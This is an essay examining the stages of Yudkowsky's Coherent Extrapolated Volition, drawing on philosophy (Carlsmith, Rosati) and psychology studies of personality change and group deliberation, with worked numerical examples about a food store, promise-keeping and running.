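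Many wishes about oneself probably start like this. Hudson's *Which personality traits can be improved without personal motivation* (Southern Methodist University) describes elementary school as "a giant intervention" meant to make children kinder, more responsible and more hardworking, among other things. Some of the children very likely come to want those qualities for themselves. Gander and Wagner (2023), in *Which positive personality traits do people want to change?*, note that people typically want to change traits that they and others think they lack. This is weaker evidence, because people may agree with their friends about their faults simply by being right about them.

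The wish was supposed to be a check on the desire, but it is a weak one if the sister got both from her mother. Her approval of her store then adds little to what we learn from the store itself, just as a second witness adds nothing if both heard the story from the same neighbour.

Excluding acquired wishes would leave hardly anyone with a wish to count. Fred's, for example, came from a myth. A wish that arose because it was useful is no more faulty for that than the desire for full shelves, which arose for the same reason.

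A more careful proposal would exclude only wishes acquired in a suspicious way. In *On the limits of idealized values*, Joe Carlsmith considers the idea that persuasion is suspect if it would have worked regardless of its content. The mother's praise looks suspect by this standard, since it would probably have made her daughter admire lavish hospitality just as easily. But Carlsmith points out that attachment to one's family or home town is partly like this too, because people who grew up elsewhere would have become attached to a different town. Applying the rule strictly would therefore exclude much of what people care about most.

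It seems better to sort the wish the same way as the desire. The judge can ask the sister whether she would still want to be thrifty if thrift saved her nothing and nobody noticed it. If she says no, her wish is derived, so new facts about the shops will weaken both the wish and the desire, and she may end up not minding the loss of either. If she says yes, her wish counts, like Fred's hope once he has stopped believing in celestial beings.

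The answer may also reveal a motive the sister didn't know about. Carlsmith gives the example of Betty, who feels passionately about a cause but would reject the feeling if she knew it came from a desire to impress her friend Beatrice. The sister may find that her wish to be thrifty is mostly a wish to please her mother, but unlike Betty, she may think that is a good reason.

Two further checks apply only to wishes that protect a desire. The first is whether the wish depends on that desire. If the sister admires thrift only because it keeps her shelves full, she would stop admiring it once she no longer cared about the shelves, so counting her admiration as extra support would count the same desire twice. To find out, the judge can imagine her without the desire for full shelves and ask whether she would still want to be thrifty.

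The second is whether the wish really favours the desire. The sister throws away out-of-date tins every spring, and a thrifty woman might buy fewer. She believes that thrift and full shelves go together because they did in her mother's kitchen. If she stops believing this, her wish to be thrifty could count against her store of tins, however free-standing the wish is.

The wish is still shaped by her upbringing. All this shows only whether she would keep it now without that influence, which is as much as anyone can ask of it.

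### Why a wish should outrank a desire

Even a wish that passes these tests is only something the person wants. Carlsmith describes Harriet, who feels a sadistic desire for her co-worker to fail and suffer, and wishes she didn't. On the usual view, an idealised Harriet has lost the sadism and kept the wish. Carlsmith asks why she should lose the sadism rather than the wish, since "both, after all, are just desires".

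A defender of CEV could say that this is just what the step means, because the step is to work out what people would want if they were as they wished to be. That is true, but it gives nobody a reason to act on the result. A defender could also reply that Harriet is in conflict with herself, and that losing the sadism would end the conflict. But she would be equally at peace if she lost the wish instead and came to terms with her sadism.

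We seem to side with Fred's hope against his hatred because his moral beliefs support the hope, and because it would grow over the years and survive the loss of the myth it came with, rather than because of its rank. His plan to kill Steve depends on a story about protecting people, which he would stop believing if he saw his own motives.

Suppose instead that a man has loved running for twenty years, but for the past month has wished he didn't, because someone at work makes jokes about joggers. Few people would conclude that he really wants to stop running, even though his wish is second-order and his love of running is not. A judge should therefore give a wish priority when it has lasted, when it would survive learning the relevant facts, and when other things the person cares about support it. Scanlon observes that Frankfurt's later articles ask how higher-order attitudes are related to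 the person who has them, so Frankfurt too seems to have thought that being higher-order didn't fully explain their importance.

This makes the step harder to carry out, because the judge now has to weigh the support for each side, and two careful judges may disagree. But it helps with another of Carlsmith's worries, that everything else is judged by the wish, which is never judged itself. He observes that people do question their ideals when they see what they would have to give up. If the runner found that becoming the father he admires meant never running again, he might decide that he had been admiring the wrong kind of father. A judge should allow for the possibility that he would correct his wish in this way because of his desire to run.

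There may also be no single person that someone wishes to be. Carlsmith says that using an idealisation procedure to settle a conflict about idealisation procedures is like telling a group that can't agree how to vote to "vote on it using the best procedure". Railton is less troubled by a similar possibility, and holds that if A+ finds several sets of wants equally appealing for A, then several things are equally good for A. This answer suits the runner, who could live happily as either kind of man, but is less helpful to someone who would be horrified in one life by what they had become in the other.

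### Whether a changed self has authority over the present one

In 1995, the philosopher Connie Rosati raised a different doubt about idealised advisers. Norlin's (1995) review of her article sets out two arguments. The first is that a person may not care about what the adviser cares about. Suppose someone freely points out their friends' faults. A fully informed adviser needs empathy to understand how this feels to the friends, and would then want the person to be gentler. But a person without empathy may not care what the adviser wants. Similarly, someone who hates chocolate has no reason to order a chocolate pie just because an imaginary version of them is obsessed with it.

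Her second argument is that no adviser could fully appreciate every life that a person might lead. Choosing between licorice and peach ice cream is easy to imagine, because eating either one leaves a person's tastes unchanged. It is much harder to compare being someone who notices and cares how other people feel with being someone of "resolute obtuseness", because each requires developing sensibilities that the other would stifle. An adviser who could appreciate both would have to be so changeable that they had no personality left on which to base a preference.

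Norlin replies that Rosati shows only that such an adviser is hard to imagine, not that one is impossible. He adds that both arguments concern advisers who know everything about a person's options, and might not apply to an adviser who knew only as much as the person is capable of knowing. He treats the question of whether ordinary people would care what their advisers wanted as empirical and does not try to answer it.

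Rosati makes a related charge, that these theories identify people with their current motives and so cannot properly address what kind of person to be. Beaulieu (1997), in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, replies that personal ideals are already among a person's motives. That seems right for this step. The woman wishes she were calm, so she already cares what a calm version of herself would want. The chocolate pie is therefore a poor comparison, though it would be a better one if the chocolate-hater had always longed to like chocolate.

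The answer works only for people who have the ideal. A tactless man who has never wished to be kinder can still ask why he should listen to a kinder version of himself. Beaulieu also argues that the changes people would undergo in becoming fully informed are beneficial. This argument is harder to apply here because calling a change beneficial requires a standard, and the woman and her calmer self may disagree about that standard. The calmer self's approval is weak evidence that the change is beneficial, since she would approve of it either way.

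Rosati's second argument does apply to the food store. An adviser who has never minded a gap on the shelf cannot easily appreciate what a full one means to the woman, and one who minds as much as she does has the same difficulty appreciating what it is like not to mind. The best available adviser may be a woman who used to mind and remembers it clearly, though she may be biased towards the life she ended up with.

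This doubt grows as the extrapolated self becomes more distant from the present one. Yudkowsky concedes that extrapolating the wish to be a better person may add a lot of distance, and that a distant enough result may be too alien for the present person to understand. He imagines an 80% chance that our distant selves attach a huge value to cheesecake for no reason we can grasp. This would be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake now, but it is probably a good reason to stop anyone destroying the cheesecakes we have. He therefore wants distant selves to have much more power to warn than to command. If a distant version of the woman warned her that she would regret selling her house to pay for a bigger cellar, the warning would deserve some weight, but that version's wishes could not justify clearing out her larder for reasons she could not follow.

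### Whether people can become as they wish

An extrapolation only has to imagine a person changing, so it does not matter whether they would manage it alone. But a judge who has to predict what a changed person would want has better evidence if some people have changed in the way they wished. Psychologists have studied this for personality traits, which are broad tendencies such as being sociable, conscientious or easily upset. Most people seem to want some change in these traits, and Hudson et al. (2018) cite questionnaires in which about 85% to 95% of people said so.

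Hudson and Fraley (2015), in *Volitional personality trait change*, followed people through two 16-week experiments. Those who began with a goal of increasing a trait tended to rate themselves higher on it over the following weeks, and also reported more of the daily behaviour that goes with it. Training people to make specific plans about what they would do and when helped them change, while a second intervention had no effect. In a later study, Hudson et al. found that people's traits changed when they carried out the new behaviour, so wanting or planning to change is not enough without it.

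All the measures in the 2015 experiments came from the participants themselves. The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, also suggested that something else, such as peer pressure, might have produced both the wish to change and the change. This is the problem of acquired wishes again. If the woman's friends are all giving up their food stores, they may have caused both her wish to give up hers and her success in doing so.

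The largest effects come from a trial of a phone app, reported in *Changing personality traits with the help of a digital personality change intervention* (Stieger, Flückiger and colleagues, 2021). The 1,523 participants each chose a trait to change, and a chatbot coached them for three months with exercises, feedback and encouragement twice a day. According to *Does realizing strengths, insight, and behavioral practice through a psychological intervention*, the most common goals were to have fewer negative emotions (26.7%), to be more conscientious (26.1%) and to be more extraverted (24.6%).

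After using the app, people who wanted more of a trait rated themselves 0.52 standard deviations higher on it. Someone who started exactly in the middle would overtake about 20 people in every 100. Those who wanted less of a trait rated themselves 0.58 lower. Friends, relatives and partners saw an increase of 0.35 in the first group and a decrease of 0.22 in the second, which was not statistically significant. The changes were still there three months later, but the comparison group got the app after only one month, so nobody knows how much people would have changed in three months without it.

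The woman is more like the people who wanted less of something, and the result for them is less certain. Their friends may have missed a real change, since it is hard to see that somebody has stopped worrying. Or people who have spent three months trying to worry less may be inclined to report that they do.

A later trial with 3,434 adults, *Can personality be deliberately changed?*, supports the second explanation. Each person in the main group chose a character strength and trained it online for eight weeks, while a second group did a placebo activity and a third waited. The training raised momentary levels of the chosen strength more than the placebo did. But the two groups gained about equally on lasting traits, and people who knew the participants saw no difference between any of the groups. Some of the benefit may therefore come from doing any structured activity that is supposed to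 help.

Indirect tests, which do not ask people to describe themselves, have given mixed results. The University of Mannheim's *Psychology Study* (2026) describes weekly training in handling stress and difficult social situations for 165 younger and older adults. One of the researchers reports in *Personality intervention affects emotional stability and extraversion similarly* that the participants became more extraverted on indirect tests but no more emotionally stable. Another recent study, however, found a change in stability on such tests. Asselmann, Allemand and colleagues, who reviewed the field, want more trials with active comparison groups, longer follow-ups, and measures of what people do.

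These studies provide little direct evidence about desires, because they measured traits. A trait covers many situations, and the woman's wish concerns one cupboard. She could become calmer in general and go on filling it, or stop minding about it and still worry about everything else. The closest evidence comes from *Personality change through a digital-coaching intervention*, which divided the traits from the app trial into narrower parts and found the strongest changes in the parts that people tend to want most. Even these are much broader than a desire for full shelves. The evidence suggests that wanting to be different and practising it can shift people somewhat, at least in their own eyes, but Fred would have to change far more than that to hate nobody.

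People can also close the gap between who they are and who they wish to be by changing the wish. *What explains personality change intervention effects?* (Krämer, Hopwood and colleagues, 2025) contrasts self-improvement with self-acceptance as ways of closing it. Yudkowsky's phrase assumes self-improvement, because it keeps the wish fixed and brings the person closer to it. But the woman might spend a year trying not to mind about her shelves and find that she still minds as much as ever but no longer thinks anything is wrong with that. Her desire for a full store would then survive this step, because she would no longer wish to lose it.

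## The effect of growing up together

The woman with the food store has a daughter who teases her about her tins and neighbours who come to borrow them. In the first three steps, these people could affect what she wants only through facts she learned, thoughts she had or ideals she held. In this step, they respond to her, and they change too. After fifty years with them, she might want her full shelves more, or less, than she would after fifty years alone.

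### Nobody grows up in a padded cell

Yudkowsky will not extrapolate people as if they lived in a padded cell, partly because that would make the model inaccurate. He also wants the extrapolation to include "memetic and social forces contributing to niceness". Memetic forces are those by which ideas spread from person to person.

These reasons can conflict. An accurate model of a village includes its feuds and fashions as well as its kindness, and some villages get nastier. Yudkowsky also concedes that nobody can really predict social life. He thinks this is no harder than predicting a single person, so the extrapolation should rely on whatever is predictable and count the rest as spread.

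Some of that spread arises because he leaves open who the person grows up with. The woman could spend her fifty years with her sister, who admires full shelves, or with her daughter, who lives above a grocer's shop and finds full shelves funny. A judge who imagines only one of these companions has already partly decided the result.

### Who decides which influences count

Yudkowsky lets the extrapolated people leave out influences such as trash-talk television. Many people would watch the most appealing show, so the standard for keeping an influence can't be how strongly it attracts people. Distinguishing the show from a long conversation with a friend requires another standard.

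He does not want programmers to supply this standard. He considers a version of his proposal that extrapolates compassion but not hatred. He argues that the decision to call compassion the good one came from somebody's own judgement, so it is already part of that person's wish to be better, and he would rather the extrapolation derive it from that wish. Likewise, he asks how the procedure could determine what is wiser "if not by looking at your judgment of wisdom".

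This looks circular, because people acquire their standards from the influences they are supposed to judge. The sister would call her mother's praise of thrift a good influence, but that praise taught her to value thrift. Yudkowsky's answer is to start with the person as they are now. One can ask which definition of wisdom one would choose after learning and thinking more, and then let that wiser self choose again. One can't do this with an invented word such as "flongy" by asking which definition one would choose if one were flongier.

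The definition is then no longer circular, but two people with different upbringings could still end up with different standards. Yudkowsky strongly dislikes settling such differences by giving the wisest and kindest people more weight, because it seems to him to disenfranchise everyone else. He adds that a majority of the extrapolated people would first have to decide how to measure wisdom and kindness.

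A judge considering a single desire can often avoid the problem by working out the result with and without the doubtful influence. If the woman would want a smaller store whether or not she had seen ten years of advertisements for tinned peaches, the judge doesn't need a view on advertising. If the advertisements do make a difference, the judge can explain to her how they work and ask whether she is happy for them to have shaped her. If her answer differs between stages of the extrapolation, both results belong in the spread.

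### Challenge and approval

Other people can challenge a desire whose purpose has lapsed. The woman's daughter might ask what the forty tins of tomatoes are for. The woman could have asked herself this during her year of thought, but people tend to look hardest for flaws in conclusions they dislike. Her daughter has the opposite preference, so she will check the arguments the woman lets through. If they argue honestly, they may find mistakes neither would have found alone.

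Like new facts, a challenge of this kind mainly affects the derived part of the desire. If the woman replies that she just likes full shelves, her daughter has found no mistake. Having to defend her tins every Christmas may even strengthen the desire, because Brauer found that repeatedly expressing an attitude can make it more extreme.

Approval works differently, because it can give an old desire a new use. Suppose the woman's neighbours come to rely on her when it snows, and think well of her for it. In the formula used earlier, this adds another derived term. If she sees a 90% chance that a full store will keep their good opinion, and this opinion has a weight of 2, the new term is 0.9 × 2 = 1.8. The strength of her desire rises from 7 to 8.8. If she then learned that she would never go hungry, she would lose the 4 that came from hunger but still have 4.8. (As before, these numbers are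 only an illustration.)

Her desire is now harder to lose, but partly for a reason she did not have when it began. A judge who saw only that it had survived fifty years might conclude that she had always wanted full shelves for their own sake. The judge should also ask whether she would still want them if the neighbours moved away or never noticed. By Mill's account, the answer could change over the years, since approval is pleasant and the praise that came with the shelves might lead her to love them, giving her a new free-standing desire.

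### Promise-keeping as a convention

Keeping promises depends on other people more deeply than keeping a store of food does. It is a convention, meaning a practice that each person has reason to keep up as long as most of the others do. The man who keeps his promises learnt to do so from adults who punished him, but the habit is useful now because his neighbours keep theirs.

Suppose the man and a neighbour often promise to help each other, and each can keep these promises or break them when it suits him. The first number in each cell is what the man gets, and the second is what his neighbour gets.

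| | Neighbour keeps promises | Neighbour breaks them |
|---|---|---|
| **Man keeps promises** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **Man breaks them** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

If both keep their word, they can plan around it, and each gets 3. If only one keeps his word, he does the work and gets nothing. The other gets 2, because he has had the help but will find it harder to get any next time. If neither keeps his word, they manage separately and get 1 each.

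So the man does better by keeping his promises if his neighbour keeps his (3 against 2), and by breaking them if his neighbour breaks his (1 against 0). In a whole town, let p be the share of people who keep their promises. On average, keeping his own gets him 3p, and breaking them gets him 2p + (1 − p), which is 1 + p. Keeping them is better when 3p is greater than 1 + p, which means that more than half the town keeps its promises.

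So nobody can work out the man's volition about promises without considering everybody else's. If the town starts with 60% of people keeping their word, the others have reason to join them, and everyone may end up with 3. If it starts with 40%, those who keep their word have reason to stop, and everyone may end up with 1. Both results are stable because nobody gains by switching alone. If the town starts near 50%, small accidents could send it either way, so the spread is large.

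If the man also wants to keep his word for its own sake, by an amount a, then keeping it is worth 3p + a to him, and he will do so as long as more than (1 − a)/2 of the town does the same. If a is 0.6, he will keep his word even when only a little more than 20% of people keep theirs. People like him make it easier for the convention to survive a period when fewer people keep their word.

They matter even more where nobody can find out who broke a promise. The breaker then loses no future help, so suppose he gets 4 instead of 2 when the other person keeps his word. Breaking promises is now worth 4p + 1 × (1 − p), or 1 + 3p, while keeping them is still worth 3p + a. The man keeps his word only if a is greater than 1, however many others keep theirs. The convention alone can't make him keep a promise he could break in secret, so if he keeps it, his desire must be at least partly free-standing,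 or he must care about the person he promised.

Conventions need care because people can get stuck in bad ones. Suppose most households in a town keep large stores of food and rush to top them up at every rumour of a shortage. The rush empties the shops for a week, and only households with stores eat well. Each household then has a good reason to keep a store because the others do, although they would all be better off if nobody rushed. If the woman lives in such a town, her purpose has not lapsed after all.

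At this step, it is better to ask whether the households, as a group, would choose their convention over the alternatives than to ask each one whether it wants a store, since every household would say yes to that. After talking it over, they would probably stop rushing to the shops. The people in the promise-keeping town would choose to keep their promises, since 3 each is better than 1 each.

### Discussion among people who agree

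Nobody has run an experiment in which people grow up together for another fifty years. The nearest evidence comes from discussions lasting minutes or days, and the results depend heavily on who takes part.

In 1969, Serge Moscovici and Marisa Zavalloni reported that French students became more extreme in their attitudes after discussing them in groups. Lamm, Trommsdorff and Rost-Schaude give the averages in *Group-Induced Extremization*, on a scale from −3 to +3. Already favourable attitudes to President de Gaulle rose from 0.90 to 1.18, and already unfavourable attitudes to Americans fell from −0.61 to −1.09. Psychologists call this group polarisation, meaning that the average moves further in the direction it already leaned.

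A group's average can become more extreme without any member becoming more extreme. Lamm and colleagues reviewed experiments in which groups, usually of four people, typically had to agree on a single answer. They imagine four people who start at +5, +2, +1 and −2 on a scale from −5 to +5, with an average of 1.5. If the one dissenter gives way and moves from −2 to 0, the average rises to 2, but the members' average distance from the midpoint falls from 2.5 to 2, so as individuals they have become more moderate.

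The dissenter may have heard more arguments for the majority's side, or just felt pressure to agree. Such pressure can't fully explain the shift, because in several studies, including the French one, the shift remained when people later answered alone. Lamm and colleagues also mention one experiment in which individuals did become more extreme, and attribute this to arguments for the side that most or all members already preferred.

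In 1970, David Myers and George Bishop showed that like-minded people can become more extreme when they talk only to each other. They put more and less racially prejudiced people into separate groups and did not require them to agree on anything. On a scale from −9 to +9, the average of the more prejudiced groups moved from −1.10 to −3.01, and that of the less prejudiced groups from 2.94 to 3.41. The gap between them grew from about 4 points to 6.4. If the woman spent her fifty years among people who all kept large stores, she could well become more extreme too.

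### Discussion among people who disagree

Evenly divided groups behave differently. *Depolarization of attitudes in groups* describes two experiments with 455 undergraduates, in groups split into two camps of similar size. The camps moved much closer together, as expected if people respond to arguments. If people mainly wanted to compare well with those on their own side, the camps should have moved apart. The group as a whole also drifted in the usual direction, but much less.

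The camps moved least on popular topics. This also suggests that arguments caused much of the movement, since people have probably already heard most of the arguments about a popular topic. The woman and her daughter, who have had the same argument about tins for years, may have little left to learn from each other.

A much larger test, America in One Room, took place in Dallas over a long weekend in September 2019. It was a deliberative poll, in which a representative sample of people answer a survey, discuss the issues in small groups, question experts and then answer the survey again. The participants were 526 registered voters from around the United States, and a control group of 844 answered the same questions without attending. *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) reports the results for 47 policy proposals, including 26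 on which Republicans and Democrats were sharply opposed.

The two parties' averages moved closer on 22 of these 26 proposals. Republican support for admitting fewer refugees fell from 65% to 34%. The control group hardly changed. People also felt warmer towards the other party. Democrats' average rating of Republicans on a "feeling thermometer" rose from 19 to 33, and Republicans' rating of Democrats rose from 20 to 35. Those who started with the most extreme views warmed the most.

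The parties sometimes moved closer without becoming more moderate. Democrats' opposition to admitting fewer refugees grew from 58% to 75%, and the parties ended up closer only because Republicans moved further in the same direction. Both parties also turned against a proposal to give every newborn a government savings bond, with support among Democrats falling from 62% to 21%. The parties moved significantly closer on only five of the 21 proposals that had not sharply divided them. This pattern fits Fishkin and colleagues' expectation that the discussions would work mainly where people had previously heard only one side.

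### What makes the difference

The organisers in Dallas designed the weekend to avoid group polarisation. Participants received arguments for and against every proposal, and moderators tried to make sure that the groups of about 13 discussed both. Participants did not have to reach agreement or vote by a show of hands, and they gave their final answers on confidential questionnaires. The experiment did not vary these features one at a time, so we can't tell from it which of them mattered. But Fishkin and colleagues cite earlier deliberative polls in which people who received only the information changed their opinions little or not at all.

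Ordinary conversation has few of these safeguards. Buder et al. (2023), in *Online interaction turns the congeniality bias into an uncongeniality bias*, ran three experiments in which 320 students in Germany could reply to comments in an online forum. The more a comment conflicted with their own view, the more likely they were to reply. This tendency was stronger when the forum as a whole was friendly to their views, and in those forums it was associated with more polarised attitudes. So contact with opponents may not moderate people who answer them in front of a friendly audience.

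People also don't always say what they think. Wuestenenk, van Tubergen and Stark (2025), in *The influence of group membership on online expressions and polarization*, showed members of an ethnic minority a discussion among members of the majority with whom they disagreed. The minority members became less likely to speak up, and more likely to depart from their own opinion when they did. Majority members who disagreed with a minority discussion became more likely to speak up, and less likely to depart from their own opinion. An observer who judged a village's wishes by its conversations would give too much weight to the people who felt comfortable in them.

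A judge can best use these findings to choose the people the woman is imagined to live among. She should spend some of her fifty years with people who keep large stores and some with people who don't, and hear both groups' reasons. She should then say privately what she wants. If her answer still depends on whom she spoke to last, that adds to the spread.

### From opinions to desires

These experiments measured opinions about policies, which are mostly opinions about means. Some of the Democrats in Dallas worried about the cost of the more ambitious economic proposals. Someone who stopped supporting the savings bonds for this reason may want children to have a good start in life just as much as before. Such a change resembles the climber's switch to three ropes and a teddy bear. It does not show that discussion can stop people from wanting something for its own sake.

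The warmer feelings between the parties are more relevant, since dislike resembles Fred's hatred of Steve more than a view about taxes does. Fishkin and colleagues explain the change partly by Allport's 1954 idea that contact reduces hostility when people meet as equals, share a goal, cooperate and have institutional support. Fred might come to hate Steve less if they spent a summer mending a roof together. His hatred might fade whether or not he wished it to, whereas in the third step a judge had to imagine it fading because he wished it to.

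But changes made in a weekend may not last. Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues (2024), in *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, surveyed the same people again ten months later. Their views on the 26 divisive proposals had moved back considerably, and no longer showed a clear effect compared with the control group. The participants had gone home to their usual friends and news during an exceptionally bitter election campaign.

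A year after the weekend, however, the participants favoured Joe Biden over Donald Trump by 28.2 percentage points, compared with 3.8 in the control group. Fishkin and colleagues think the weekend had made people more engaged with politics. Participants followed the campaign more closely than the control group and were more likely to think their own opinions worth hearing. They also knew more about who controlled Congress, although the weekend had not covered this and they had shown no gain immediately afterwards.

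This may be the closest the study comes to an acquired desire. Perhaps some people read up on politics to prepare for a discussion and then found they liked following it. That is speculation, since nobody asked them whether they wanted to follow politics for its own sake. But it is a reason not to judge the effect of company only by whether people's opinions on particular questions have changed.

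People's return to old opinions suggests that their surroundings keep many of their opinions in place, so a single good conversation with her daughter might change the woman's mind for only a few days. To find out what shared growth over the fifty years would do to her desire, a judge has to imagine her living in different company for years.

### Love that adds up and hatred that cancels

CEV is supposed to act on wishes that many people share, so a desire that survives in one person still has to be combined with everyone else's. Yudkowsky argues that kind wishes have an advantage in this step. He writes that Israelis and Palestinians hate each other, as do Catholics and Protestants in Belfast, and that these hatreds oppose one another. But Gandhi and Martin Luther King both loved everyone, so in his view their wishes add up, like the photons in a laser.

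Suppose there are two villages of 100 people each. Everyone wants their own village to flourish and the other ruined, and all these wishes are equally strong. Each village has 100 wishes for it and 100 against, so they cancel. If ten people in each village come to love everybody, each village has 110 wishes in its favour and 90 against. These 20 people change the result for both villages, although the other 180 still hate their neighbours.

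The argument is less convincing when the groups are unequal, because a large group's hatred of a small one adds up just as love does. If one village has 150 people and the other has 50, and everyone hates the other village, the large village has a majority of 100 in its favour and the small one has a majority of 100 against it.

Yudkowsky's partial answer is that coherence gives strong, settled wishes more weight than weak, muddled ones, rather than taking a majority vote. It should also be easier to block an agreement than to create one. The 50 villagers presumably care more about not being ruined than the 150 care about ruining them, and if they care more than three times as much, their wish prevails. But later in the same essay, he treats these rules as extras that the first version of the procedure might not include.

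Yudkowsky also admits that selfish wishes can reinforce each other. If only 20% of people cared about being nice, the other 80% might agree on a rule that let anyone with a computer create innocent beings and torture them. The rule would harm none of the people voting on it, so their wishes would not conflict. Yudkowsky doubts that most people are like this, but calls his own grounds for the doubt worthless as reasoning. He would not rig the procedure to exclude the possibility, though he would let a human judge switch the procedure off.

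In a note added to his later wiki entry in 2023, Yudkowsky accepts a further problem that Thomas Cederborg had pointed out. It arises if people bargain over the future knowing that, if they fail to agree, one of them at random will become dictator. Suppose 1% of people truly want to create a hell for everybody else, and that this hell is 100 times as bad as a heaven would be good. For the others, failing to agree then carries an expected loss of 0.01 × 100 = 1, as much as heaven is worth, so they would give the 1% almost anything to avoid it. Instead of cancelling out, their hatred gives the 1% more bargaining power. Yudkowsky concludes that nobody should start from that kind of bargaining, so whether love has the advantage depends on how one combines people's wishes.

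### The three desires in company

The woman's desire for a full store mostly neither adds to other people's desires nor cancels them. A thousand people who each want their own shelves full don't want the same thing, though they can all have what they want if the shops are well stocked. Yudkowsky makes a similar point about pizza. If people agree that they don't want to be killed but disagree about toppings, an AI should protect them and leave the toppings alone. The underlying wish that people should not go hungry does add up, at least among those who wish it for others too. Acting on that wish would mean keeping the town supplied and letting the woman arrange her own cupboard.

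Her own desire could grow or weaken over the fifty years. Her daughter's arguments would weaken the derived part, but the neighbours' good opinion could replace what was lost. She might well end up with a smaller store, mainly for lending.

Promise-keeping is the best candidate for a desire that different people's wishes reinforce. The man wants to keep his word, his neighbours want him to, and he wants them to keep theirs. Growing up together would probably strengthen the desire in a town where most people already keep their promises. It might also teach him which promises nobody should keep. Two burglars who promise not to inform on each other both want the promise kept, but the people they rob would object. The convention gives less support to his promise to someone who has died, since the dead can't keep promises in return, although people may like to live in a town where others will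 honour their last requests.

The runner's fifty years should include the running that did not fit into his year of thought. He will have good seasons and injuries, and if he is forty now, he will be ninety by the end. If he joins a club, he may find that he runs partly to see his friends. If his knees give out at seventy and he is still content to come every Sunday for the breakfast after the run, then company had become much of what he wanted. If he watches the others finish and longs to be running, he still wants to run.

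His desire to run hardly affects anyone outside his family, so it does not combine with other people's desires the way a desire for promise-keeping does. At most, people could agree that those who want to run should have somewhere to do it.

### What is lost without this step

Yudkowsky's later three-part list omits shared growth but still leaves some room for conversation. In his example, someone who wants revenge on the Capulet family might give it up after a long talk about what revenge does to civilisations. He counts this as considering more arguments. That category also covers much of what the woman's daughter does when she challenges the tins, since a person with enough time might think of the same arguments alone.

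It does not cover approval or conventions so easily. Knowing that the neighbours would admire her store is different from living among them for years and coming to care what they think. A man who thinks by himself about promises has to take other people's behaviour as given. He can work out that he should keep his word if more than half the town keep theirs, but whether they will keep theirs depends on what the others conclude, and they are waiting to see what he does.

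Leaving the step out would also protect the woman from fifty years of like-minded friends talking her into a bigger cellar, and the judge would not have to choose her companions. But other people, including her mother, have already influenced her all her life. Extrapolating her alone would keep that influence and exclude anyone who might have argued against it.

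## Where the steps conflict and whether order matters

Taken one at a time, the four steps affect the three test desires roughly as follows.

| Desire | More knowledge | Faster thought | Wished-for self | Growing up together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A full food store | Weakens | Probably weakens | Weakens for the woman, but not for her sister | Depends on the company |
| Keeping promises | Strengthens a little | Depends on who received the promise | Strengthens | Strengthens if most others keep theirs |
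| Running | Strengthens a little | Depends on whether he loves running or only its benefits | Depends on which ideal matters more to him | Depends on his knees and his friends |

The steps conflict most clearly over the food store. Facts about the shops weaken the woman's desire, but fifty years among neighbours who admire her shelves could strengthen it again. The conflict is smaller for the man who keeps his promises. A year's thought might persuade him that he cares only about promises to friends, but he also wishes to be a man anyone can trust, which would mean keeping the others too. The runner has more reason to go out in the morning once he knows how much running does for his heart, but he would have less reason if he became the easy-going father he wishes to be.

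When two steps have opposite effects on a desire, the effects can add, so that the order doesn't matter. The woman's desire starts with a strength of 7. The facts about the shops reduce it to 3.25, and her neighbours' good opinion adds 1.8, bringing it to 5.05. If her neighbours' opinion comes first, her desire rises to 8.8 and then falls to the same 5.05. New facts and a year's thought also give the same result in either order. The facts lower her estimate of the chance of an emergency to 5%, and with thought she realizes that staying with her daughter would cover three-quarters of emergencies, so she puts the chance of needing the store at 1.25%.

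The order of the steps matters only when one step changes something that another depends on. This is most likely with the step that makes people more like who they wish they were, because that wish often depends on what they believe.

### Agreement and spread

Yudkowsky expects the first two steps to bring people closer together. Some disagreements come from different guesses about simple facts, so knowing more should increase coherence. Others come from poor solutions to problems, which thinking faster should help with. He also mentions impulses that would matter less if we were the people we wish we were, but he does not say that this step increases coherence. Elsewhere he writes that the wish to be better can raise or lower a person's spread.

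These remarks are connected, although coherence is agreement between people and spread is uncertainty about one person. Yudkowsky counts agreement as coherence only where the volitions are "unmuddled and unspread". Suppose the woman and her daughter both learn that the shops are reliable, and agree that nobody in the family needs a large stockpile. If the woman then can't decide whether she wants to be carefree or well prepared, her volition becomes uncertain and the agreement weakens.

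One might therefore put the wish last, so that facts and thought settle as much as possible before it adds any uncertainty. But the order can also change the result the woman reaches.

### Learning before or after the wish

So far the woman has simply wished to stop minding gaps on the shelf. Suppose instead that she wishes to be someone who prepares for real dangers and doesn't fuss over imaginary ones. Then she is glad to care about full shelves as long as she thinks her store will probably protect her, but would rather care much less if she thinks it probably won't.

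Rule 1 puts this into numbers, but like the formula for the strength of a desire, it is only an illustration. Under this rule, the wish step multiplies a, the free-standing part of her desire, by 0.2 if b is below 0.5 and by 1.5 otherwise. As before, b is her estimate of the chance that the store will save her from hunger. She starts with b = 0.8, v = 5 and a = 3, and learning about the shops lowers b to 0.05.

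| Order | After the first step | After the second step |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge, then wish | 0.05 × 5 + 3 = 3.25 | 0.05 × 5 + 0.6 = 0.85 |
| Wish, then knowledge | 0.8 × 5 + 4.5 = 8.5 | 0.05 × 5 + 4.5 = 4.75 |

With the same facts and the same ideal, the woman ends up either hardly caring about her shelves or loving them for their own sake more than she does today, depending on the order of the steps. The order matters here only because her wish is assumed to depend on b. If the wish step always multiplied a by 0.2, both orders would give 0.85.

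In the second order, the wish step used a belief that turned out to be wrong, and nobody went back to check. By her own standard, the woman is now fussing over an imaginary danger. One remedy is to repeat the wish step now that she knows the facts. Her a then falls from 4.5 to 0.9, then to 0.18, and so on towards 0. Repeating the step in the first order also takes a towards 0, starting with a fall from 0.6 to 0.12, so both orders reach the same steady state, with a total of 0.25.

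This agreement suggests that the order of the steps doesn't matter here, but the result may still be wrong. If the woman wished to care a fifth as much as before, her wish was met when a reached 0.6. Each further repetition removes four-fifths of what remains, so a approaches zero even though she wished only to care less. Before repeating the step, a judge should ask whether she still wants to change.

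### Yudkowsky's remarks on order

Repetition also matters in Yudkowsky's own account. He writes that the order of evaluation cannot be recursive but "can iterate into a steady state". For example, a person may revise their definition of wisdom after learning and thinking more, then revise it again as that wiser self, moving further from where they started each time. Yudkowsky compares this to climbing a mountain from the foothills of one's current self, with nobody at the top to help.

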